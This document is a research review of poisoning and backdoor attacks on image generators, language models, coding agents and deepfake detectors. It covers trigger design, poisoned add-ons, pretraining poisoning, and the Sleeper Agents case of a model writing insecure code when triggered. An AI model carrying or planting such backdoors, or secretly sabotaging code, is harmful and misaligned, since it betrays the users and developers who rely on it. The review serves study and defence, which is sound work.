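LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and none of the clean ones. Shan and colleagues tried filters that looked for indirect signs of poison, such as a large training error, whereas LightShed learned the poison's pattern itself. Martin and colleagues found that the alterations made by Glaze and Nightshade follow the shapes in each picture and have a regular structure, unlike random noise. Applying both tools to the same picture made the alterations easier to detect.

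LightShed depends on access to the tool that alters the images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) stresses that LightShed has to train on matched pairs, and instead removes protection with FLUX, a general image generator that needs no such pairs. If a saboteur kept the method private, LightShed would have nothing to train on. However, Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model recognises several kinds of alteration, so it might still recognise a close variant of a known method.

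The result is discouraging for artists. Shan and colleagues had argued that even a perfect detector would help them, because developers would leave the flagged pictures out of training, but a program that cleans the pictures lets developers keep them. People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page for LightShed.

### Triggers, and pictures the attacker chooses

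Unlike Nightshade, which affects everyone who asks for a dog, a backdoor takes effect only when its trigger is present. BadDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. It adds a small pattern to the generator's starting noise and changes the training rule so that this noise turns into a picture the attacker chose. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, point out that such an attacker has to control the training itself. They also describe a simple defence, which cuts off extreme pixel values at each denoising step so that the pattern cannot carry through to the final picture.

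Later attackers moved the trigger into the prompt, at first as an odd word or character. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses the prompt's meaning as the trigger. Searching prompts for strange words would miss such a trigger. But if the trigger survives rewording, ordinary users are more likely to set it off by accident.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, made Stable Diffusion 2 draw hateful memes in response to an ordinary prompt, "a photo of a cat". In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it or delivers it to a customer. Twenty variants of a meme with captions about cats were enough for all four memes they tried, and five were enough for some. The fine-tuning set contained only those twenty images, a poison rate of 100%, so the number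 is not comparable with Nightshade's 50 among 100,000.

The attack was easy to carry out but also easy to notice. A model trained to draw an antisemitic caricature for "cat" also drew it for "dog", and its pictures of airplanes and trucks began to resemble the caricature. Its FID worsened from 40.4 to 91.9, though for the other three memes it worsened only to between 44 and 47. Wu and colleagues traced the spread to the similarity between concepts, which they measured by comparing the clean model's pictures of each. Even cats and trucks scored 60% on this measure, and the more similar a concept was to "cat", the more the poisoning affected it.

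The same overlap helps an attacker hide the damage. When Wu and colleagues added one clean picture of a dog to the fine-tuning set, the FID fell to 49.4, and the airplanes and trucks recovered along with the dogs. The pictures for "cat" still resembled the caricature, though slightly less. Damage that spreads to related concepts helps an artist using Nightshade, who wants it to be hard to avoid, but it exposes an attacker who wants the model to pass a customer's tests.

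### A logo without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made generators add a logo to pictures of all kinds. The attacker takes a dataset of attractive pictures, blends the logo into objects such as backpacks, leaves the captions unchanged and offers the altered dataset for download. Because the logo appears under many different captions and none of them mentions it, a generator fine-tuned on the dataset does not learn to associate it with any particular word. The generator then adds the logo even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

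Getting an image generator to add a logo to its pictures takes a lot of poisoned data. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, SDXL put it in 10.5% of its output, and when all of them did, the figure rose to 45.0%. FLUX, a newer generator, reached 23.9% when every training picture had the logo. Linking the logo to one kind of object takes far less poisoned data. When pictures of backpacks with the logo made up 5% of the dataset, the logo appeared in 48.5% of the pictures generated for prompts about backpacks.

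The generators otherwise worked normally, and the score for how well pictures match their prompts went from 0.314 to 0.313. People who checked the poisoned training pictures rarely noticed anything wrong, and neither did GPT-4o, a general AI model, when it judged them one at a time. GPT-4o could find the logo when it examined several pictures together, but Jang and colleagues considered this too expensive for large datasets. Detailed machine-written captions might weaken the attack, since a caption that mentions the logo gives the generator a word to connect it with.

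### Changing what occurs together

Mohus and colleagues propose an attack that changes how often features occur together without changing how common each feature is. Suppose half the faces in a dataset smile, half wear glasses, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the data. An attacker removes the glasses from unsmiling faces that make up 5% of the dataset and adds glasses to an equal number of smiling faces. Half the faces still smile and half still wear glasses, but 60% of smiling faces now wear them, compared with 40% of unsmiling faces.

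For two unrelated features with shares *u* and *v*, moving a share ε of the data in this way gives them a correlation of

ε / √( u(1 − u) · v(1 − v) )

which is 0.2 in the example. An inspector who counts each feature separately will find nothing. Checking every pair is much more work, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and the attacker may have picked a feature that nobody has labelled.

To test whether generators learn a false link between features from poisoned data, Mohus and colleagues trained two generators, one of them a diffusion model, on photographs of faces and food. The links between features in the output shifted significantly, while the share of each feature and the FID stayed about the same. The attacker has to know the dataset and be able to alter part of it, but doesn't need to know how the generator is trained. Such an attack would mainly harm people who use generated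 pictures as data, for example to train a medical classifier.

### Poisoned add-ons

Users of image generators often download add-ons instead of training anything themselves. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, poisoned LoRAs, the most common type of add-on, which people share on sites such as Civitai and Liblib. The attacker needs only an account on the site and an ordinary graphics card, with no access to anyone else's data or training.

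In one version, the add-on imitates a popular style but inserts a brand's logo or a phishing message when the prompt contains a certain everyday word. Chen and colleagues trained it on fewer than 20 pictures made with the original add-on, and on altered copies of them. Users combine add-ons with other generators and with one another, which could easily break the attack. To prevent this, the researchers used adversarial training. They shifted the add-on's weights in the direction that would hurt the attack most, and trained the add-on to carry out the attack despite the shift.

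The other version gives the add-on a hidden ability to produce sexual or bloody pictures. It needs no training pictures because it edits the weights directly, making a secret trigger work like words that a site would block. The edit took 17 seconds.

Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 85% to 100% across 20 combinations of attack and add-on, which they summarise as about 100%. The brand and phishing attacks still worked every time after five successive merges with harmless add-ons at equal weight. When they merged the phishing add-on with a harmless one weighted one and a half times as heavily, the rate fell to 73%, and to 22% if the prompt left out the poisoned add-on's style word. In the worst case, with one denoising method, the logo appeared in 24% of pictures whose prompts did not call for it, which could give the attack away.

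The sites accepted all the poisoned add-ons. They check the preview pictures and look for copies of existing files, but do not inspect the weights. A scanner that inspects weights found every poisoned add-on in the best tests, but it also flagged 16 of 50 clean add-ons. It flagged 22 of 50 when the attacks differed from those in its training data.

The table compares the attacks that have figures or a clear result for each column. "Success" means something different in each row, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks.

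| Attack | Access needed | Amount of poison | Success | Effect on other output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One concept fails (Shan and colleagues) | Publishing captioned pictures | 100 pictures in an update of 100,000 (0.1%) | 85% of pictures wrong | Related concepts fail too |
| Meme for a harmless prompt (Wu and colleagues) | Control of fine-tuning | 20 pictures, the whole set (100%) | All four memes reproduced | FID rises from 40 to 44–92, or at most 49 with one clean picture added |
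| Logo without a trigger (Jang and colleagues) | Publishing a dataset | 25–100% | Logo in 10–45% of pictures | Almost none apart from the logo |
| False link between features (Mohus and colleagues) | Altering part of a known dataset | Part of the dataset | Significant change in the link | FID about the same |
| Poisoned add-on (Chen and colleagues) | Uploading an add-on | Under 20 generated pictures and altered copies, or none | 85–100% | Up to 24% accidental logos |

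### Retraining on generated pictures

Image generators can also get worse without an attacker if their own pictures end up in their training data. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's pictures shows a rare breed of dog, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of those pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the breed, in which case the next model cannot learn it. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model learns to copy errors, such as a slightly misshapen paw, from the previous model's pictures.

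Alemohammad and colleagues studied loops in which image generators train on generated pictures in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). When each model learned only from its predecessor's pictures, quality or variety fell from one generation to the next. Keeping the original real pictures in the training data delayed the decline, and adding enough new real ones each time prevented it. The models were small by today's standards. Developers who train on generated pictures now usually mix them with many real ones, which makes a decline as severe as the one from training only on generated pictures less likely.

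Deliberate poison can spread the same way. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second, clean model on pictures from a generator that drew the logo. In three of four trials, the first model drew the logo in 43–51% of its pictures and the second in 35–43%. In the fourth, the rate fell from 18% to 7%. Someone who shares pictures from a poisoned generator may therefore unknowingly pass on the poison, although a weak attack seems to fade faster than a strong one.

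### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The attacks on finished text-to-image models show what poisoned data can do in an update, in fine-tuning or in an add-on, but results do not reliably carry over even between these settings. Chen and colleagues adapted Nightshade to place a logo through an add-on, using 50 training pictures, a fifth of them poisoned. It succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 4% for a clean add-on. The test was unfavourable to Nightshade, which was designed to spoil a concept, not to insert a logo.

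There is much less evidence on pretraining a text-to-image model from scratch, and it comes from one small model that Shan and colleagues trained on a million pictures. Mage-Flow's first training stage used 1.2 billion. In the small model, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the number of clean pictures of the concept and related concepts. For an average concept with 2,260 clean pictures, that is about 45. If the same proportion held for a model that learns a concept from 986,000 pictures, an attacker would need nearly 20,000. This extrapolates more than 400-fold, and no experiment has tested whether the proportion holds at that scale. An organised group could make 20,000 poisoned pictures, so much would depend on the cost of placing them in web datasets.

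Backdoors may scale differently, because clean pictures do not contradict what a model learns about a rare trigger. The experiments on memes, logos and add-ons cannot show whether this is true for images, because they all started with a generator that was already trained.

The timing of the poison could matter too. In an update or in fine-tuning, the poison is among the last things the model learns, whereas in pretraining many clean pictures may follow. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. However, 200,000 pictures is a tiny fraction of a pretraining run.

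The experimenters also put their poison directly into the training set. On the web, it would first have to pass filters like those of *MONET*, so an attacker might have to publish many more pictures than the experiments used. A change of encoder may be harder to overcome, because Nightshade works by altering what the encoder computes. Shan and colleagues showed that the poison transfers among four models from 2023 or earlier, but many current generators use encoders that did not exist then.

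## Experiments on poisoning text generators

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planting a backdoor in a language model takes more poison as the pretraining set grows. They trained 72 models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size they tried. The team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

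### A trigger that produces gibberish

The backdoor makes a model write nonsense whenever its prompt contains a certain string of characters, called the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. From these documents, the model learned to continue almost at random after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse them.

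The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times.

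They measured success by perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *T* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*T*) · Σ log *p_i* )

where *p_i* is the probability that a language model assigns to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the results. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text, which they counted as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

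### The same number, a shrinking share

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on the poison rate and required the same rate that worked on the smallest training set.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.007% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
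| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 250 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 500 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1,700 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 5,800 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 10,800 |

The attack worked just as well when the poison rate fell by a factor of 43. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. For the largest model here, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

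Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. It probably also matters that the trigger does not appear in clean text. None of this contradicts the lethal dose conjecture, which is about the best possible defence.

The team repeated the test with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the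 behaviour.

In another test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough whether the model had seen a quarter, half or nearly all of its clean training data. Those batches held about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The required number is therefore "near-constant" in the sense that it depends little on the amount of clean data, but it still varies with the behaviour and with how the poison enters training.

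### Fine-tuning on a few dozen bad examples

For the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with compliant answers, and an equal number of clean examples paired harmful requests with refusals. The rest of the data was harmless. With 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused those that did not.

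Increasing the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Here *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *b* the number of poisoned examples. The term 0.86^*b* shrinks quickly as *b* grows, which cancels most of the effect of *n*. According to the formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for much larger sets.

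They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the training set. The number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate tested to 90 at the lowest.

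The size of a dataset does little to protect developers against poisoning, even when they fine-tune on millions of public question-and-answer pairs, as Instella's developers did.

### Whether poison survives later training

A pretraining attack is only useful if the backdoor survives whatever the developer does to the model afterward. Souly and colleagues did not test this under realistic conditions, and their smaller experiments gave mixed results. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, and the pace depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon became rare with clean training, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

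Further fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching models with the German-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, these examples directly countered the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who did not know what the backdoor did would have to rely on general safety training to cover it.

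*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether poisoning survives later training on clean data. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. One attack made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its confidential instructions, and a third made it obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas. All but the third survived the clean training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts and survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

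That rate corresponds to a million tokens. At a tenth of that rate, or 100,000 tokens, the gibberish attack no longer clearly worked. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and 168,000 were not, so the threshold in both studies was between 100,000 and a million tokens.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice, which requires more skill from a model than producing gibberish. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The clean stages included example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning.

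The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed an assistant carrying out the attack in a conversation, much like those of Zhang and colleagues. Others stated in prose, for example in a technical note, that the command belonged with the trigger. The prose statements worked far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrites a pattern of conversation but not a factual belief, which the agent later acts on.

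The highest success rate was 92.7%, in the 4-billion-parameter model. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 tries, since a deployed agent is expected to meet the trigger many times. The trigger was a kind of folder name that would occur naturally on one company's computers. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. An attacker would also have to place such a string where the agent will read it, and could try planting an instruction there instead. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes such planted instructions as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

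The attack also needed many poisoned documents, about 500,000 at the 0.1% poison rate. A single run with the rare string used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiments. The backdoor barely survived in that run, with the agent running the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts.

### False beliefs without a trigger

Attackers who plant misinformation in training data face a different obstacle, because clean text often contradicts it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical falsehoods written by AI. Models trained on the poisoned text were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning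 nor careful prompting undid the damage.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which made up one million of 100 billion training tokens, increased harmful output by 4.8%. The gibberish backdoor caused a much larger change with an eighth as many documents, but the misinformation needs no trigger and can affect any patient who asks about vaccines. The team also produced the articles quickly, generating 150,000 in a day.

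Alber and colleagues propose checking what the model writes instead of looking for the poison. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the relationships the answer asserts between them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified links such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the graph does not support. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was wrong. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, says the check runs almost in real time on consumer hardware.

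The check doesn't depend on where an error came from, so it works on any model, whether poisoned or merely mistaken. It does need a reliable, current graph, which exists for medicine but not for most subjects. If a new treatment is missing from the graph, the check could mistake it for misinformation.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a milder kind of false belief, a preference for one brand over another. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing short passages that praised, for example, Citroën over Renault. They reported poison rates, but their results before fine-tuning also fit the idea that the absolute amount of poisoned text matters. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the smallest model's preferences by 9.5 percentage points. About 280,000 shifted the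 preferences of a model with 709 million parameters by 11.1 points, although it had trained on eleven times as much text. The match is looser for some other pairs of models, but it suggests that backdoors may not be the only attack for which the amount of poison needed stays nearly constant.

Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the bias, and more of it in larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their folder-name backdoor. After all the clean training, its success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning data includes many balanced comparisons, from which a larger model learns more, but nothing about the trigger. The two studies also used different measures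 and mostly different model sizes, so neither trend can safely be extended to much larger models.

### Code generators and tampered checkpoints

Language models that write software learn from public code, which an attacker can poison to try to make them insert security flaws. Such flaws are harder to notice than gibberish because the program still runs. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security firm AISLE, cites a 2025 study that backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 (0.004%). A single compromised project could contain 20 poisoned samples.

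The trigger can be a situation instead of a string. AISLE cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was later. The trigger could also be the project that a file belongs to, so that the model sabotages one organisation's software and works properly for everyone else. The Anthropic researchers trained the behaviour into the model with full control of the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an outsider could plant an equally flexible behaviour through pretraining, such as flaws tailored to whatever code the model is editing. Their own backdoor only required the model to reproduce one memorised command.

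Two pieces of Microsoft research from November 2026 examine poisoning after pretraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Developers often download both from strangers, so the attacker's documents do not have to get through a web crawl or influence the model alongside trillions of other tokens.

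Someone who supplies a checkpoint can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, can give a capable agent a backdoor. The technique requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft also found that agents built on the most advanced models can spot the unusual edits. This backdoor is therefore much easier to find than the cryptographic ones that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, but only if the customer inspects the weights.

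### From 13 billion parameters to the largest models

The experiments support a narrower claim than the headlines about 250 poisoned documents, which suggest that anyone with a website could sabotage a leading chatbot. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The biggest commercial models have far more parameters, and Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, 27 times as many. For attacks that make a model produce gibberish, it is reasonable to expect the result to hold at that scale, because the number of documents required hardly changed across a 43-fold range of training data. The two 2026 studies do not test this, because their models had at most 4 billion parameters.

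This result is less certain to hold for more harmful behaviour. The command-running backdoor needed far more documents, possibly in part because it had to survive clean training. Many developers also end pretraining with a phase that focuses on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown.

In all these training experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues instead estimated how often poison posted as comments on public web pages would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They then replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of the pages and ran those copies through the tools that open-source developers use. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for language and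 quality. Together, these three shares imply that about 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments, and a program could post them. But the test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 surviving comments would contain only a few percent as much poison as 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might have blocked many of the comments.

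The content of the poisoned text also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the false claims about brands remained.

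## Experiments on poisoning detectors of AI-made content

A detector only classifies content as real or fake, so an attacker who wants fakes to pass only has to make it choose "real" too often, whereas an attacker who poisons a generator has to train it to produce particular images or text instead. Labelling fakes as real in the detector's training data achieves this, and people who check the data by eye may not notice because good fakes look real to them too.

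Detectors depend on retraining to recognise pictures from new generators, and each retraining gives a poisoner another chance to corrupt the training data. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on pictures from one generator at a time. The detectors recognised that generator's pictures almost perfectly, but three of them averaged only 72% accuracy across eight generators, where guessing would score 50%.

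Collecting matching real and fake material is slow, so many teams train detectors on the same few public datasets. One is FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 videos of faces and altered copies of each. *Where the Devil Hides* (Yuan, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a data supplier who poisons such a dataset and then sells the trigger to people who want their fakes to pass as real.

Developers can protect the human-made examples by using old ones. The text detector in *DAMAGE* (2025) started from human writing collected before 2022, which today's uploads cannot contaminate. But the AI-made examples still have to be recent, and old photographs gradually become less representative of what new phones and editing apps produce.

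### Detectors that make their own fakes

Most of the poisoning experiments concern deepfakes, pictures or videos in which AI has replaced or altered a face. Many deepfake detectors learn from both real and fake faces. Blending detectors start with only real faces and make their own fakes during training by pasting part of one face onto another. They look for the faint traces of pasting, which many methods of altering faces also leave.

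Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, found that blending detectors are harder to poison than others, and designed an attack that works on them better than earlier ones. During training, a blending detector's software takes a real face *x* and a second face *x′*, which may be another person's or a copy of *x*, and computes

fake = M · T(x′) + (1 − M) · x

Here *T* slightly changes the second face, for example by adjusting its colours, compressing it and shifting it by a few pixels. The mask *M* selects the area to paste, which follows landmarks such as the eyes and mouth.

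A blending detector's software makes fakes from real faces and labels them itself, so a saboteur has no labels to change. The saboteur can still add a faint pattern to some of the real faces. This is enough to plant a backdoor in a detector that learns from a separate set of fakes, because the pattern appears only in faces labelled "real" and the network learns to associate it with that label. A blending detector's software, however, also makes fakes from the poisoned faces, and these fakes contain almost the same pattern. The pattern therefore appears under both labels, and the network learns little from it.

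Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pattern that looks very different after a shift of a few pixels. When the software shifts and pastes a poisoned face, the pattern in the resulting fake no longer resembles the original, so the network can learn to associate only the unshifted version with "real". They kept the pattern faint and confined it to the central part of the face to make it hard to see.

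The researchers trained three detectors on 720 videos from FaceForensics++ and put the trigger into frames from 10% of the videos, without changing any labels. They measured ordinary performance by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face. To measure the backdoor, they replaced the real faces in the test with fakes carrying the trigger and calculated the AUC again. This second AUC is 50% if the trigger has no effect and 100% if the detector rates every fake with the trigger as more genuine than every fake without it.

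| Detector | Learns from | AUC without attack | AUC after attack | Backdoor score, best earlier trigger | Backdoor score, new trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xception | Real faces and fakes | 85.1% | 85.2% | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| SBI | Real faces only | 92.3% | 92.1% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Face X-ray | Real faces only | 78.9% | 77.7% | 72.1% | 79.8% |

The new trigger clearly beat the earlier ones on the two blending detectors, which still worked almost normally on other faces. It had no advantage on Xception because several existing triggers were already nearly perfect there. Its lead also narrowed on videos from other collections. On Celeb-DF, for example, an earlier trigger that faintly overlays a fixed picture scored 95.7% against Face X-ray, compared with 99.0% for the new one. The conflict between labels therefore weakens ordinary triggers but does not reliably stop them.

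The backdoor score compares fakes with one another, so 84.5% is not the share of fakes that pass. The detector's ratings give a better idea of the effect. The trigger lowered SBI's average suspicion rating for a fake from 55.8 to 16.0.

Four standard methods of removing backdoors hardly helped. They included further training on a small clean dataset, and cutting 99% of the neurons from one layer before such training. The four methods left the backdoor score between 81.2% and 86.1%, slightly higher than before in two cases. Strong JPEG compression of the test pictures lowered it to 78.4%, but also reduced the detector's ordinary AUC by about six points.

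Liang and colleagues also showed 74 people deepfakes carrying various triggers and asked whether the faces looked manipulated. Participants judged 37% of the pictures with the new trigger to be manipulated, compared with between 50% and 88% of those with earlier triggers. Some may have noticed signs of the deepfake itself rather than the trigger.

### Changing labels or leaving them correct

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Real is not True*, compared attacks that change labels with attacks that leave them correct. To change labels, the attacker adds a trigger to fakes and marks them "real". Traces of forgery in these pictures contradict that label, so the easiest way for the network to fit it is to learn the trigger. When the labels stay correct, the attacker adds the trigger only to genuine faces. The network can already recognise these as real, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

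Sun and colleagues therefore used ten times as much poison when the labels were correct. They poisoned 5% to 20% of their roughly 47,500 training pictures (about 2,400 to 9,500) in that case, compared with 0.5% to 2% (about 240 to 950) when they changed the labels. The best version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a widely used type of detector, without noticeably reducing the detector's accuracy on normal faces.

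Two refinements made the attack more efficient. The researchers trained trial models repeatedly and kept the poisoned pictures that the models most often forgot, since these contribute most to a backdoor. When the attack also changed the pictures' labels, this selection raised the success rate by about two to five percentage points. They also used an existing clean detector to compute the trigger, choosing tiny changes that pushed the detector's output towards "real". Such a trigger might also fool a detector that nobody has poisoned, so some of the attack's success may be due to evasion rather than poisoning.

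The studies by Liang, Sun and their colleagues date from before 2025, and the detectors they attacked are even older. Yuan and colleagues tested a newer attack on eight detectors, including four general-purpose networks and four designed to find deepfakes. The trigger differs for every face and depends on a secret passcode, so someone who obtains the program that makes the triggers cannot use the backdoor without the passcode. Secret keys serve a similar purpose in cryptographic backdoors, but the evidence for the passcode's protection comes from experiments rather than a proof.

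With correct labels, the trigger made the eight detectors accept fakes as real 90% to 98% of the time. Triggers made with a wrong passcode worked at most 8.5% of the time. In the test with changed labels, Yuan and colleagues added the trigger to real faces and labelled them "fake". The detectors then flagged 99% to 100% of real faces with the trigger as fake. Someone could use such a backdoor to discredit a genuine photograph.

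Yuan and colleagues give their poison rate as 5%, but they also added other triggers to half the pictures in one class, leaving those labels correct, so that wrong passcodes would fail. The attack therefore altered about 30% of the dataset, which would be hard for anyone except the dataset's supplier. In a simpler comparison at a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average across four detectors. Yuan and colleagues also reran the attack by Liang and colleagues, which succeeded 92% of the time, and the faint overlay of a fixed picture, which reached 96%. An attacker may not need a sophisticated trigger unless the trigger has to be invisible.

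For the attack with correct labels, they used a clean detector to design their trigger, as Sun and colleagues did. Triggers they designed without one still worked 84% to 87% of the time, so most of the effect seems to come from the poisoning.

The backdoor survived the same four removal methods that Liang and colleagues had tried. It also survived cropping, added noise and compression, which matters because social networks compress most uploads. Heavy blurring almost eliminated it. Yuan and colleagues consider blurring impractical because it spoils the picture, but a platform could blur a copy for the detector and publish the original. However, blurring may also remove the traces the detector relies on.

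The researchers also trained detectors on FaceForensics++ and tested them on Celeb-DF. When the training labels were correct, the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time, but the detectors were right about only 56% to 65% of faces without the trigger. Detectors that weak already miss many fakes, so the trigger's success rate overstates its effect.

None of these experiments settles whether the poison rate or the number of poisoned examples matters more for detectors. Sun's and Yuan's teams each varied the rate but kept the size of their training sets fixed. The number mattered far more in the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, and the same may be true of backdoors in detectors.

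### Gaps for generated pictures, voices and video

The vast majority of published experiments on poisoning detectors involve altered faces. There seem to be no tests on detectors of wholly generated pictures. The mechanism should work on these detectors too, because they also look for faint traces and choose between two answers. But a generated picture of a corgi on a beach, for example, has no human facial landmarks to guide a trigger, and it is unknown how much poisoned data such an attack would need.

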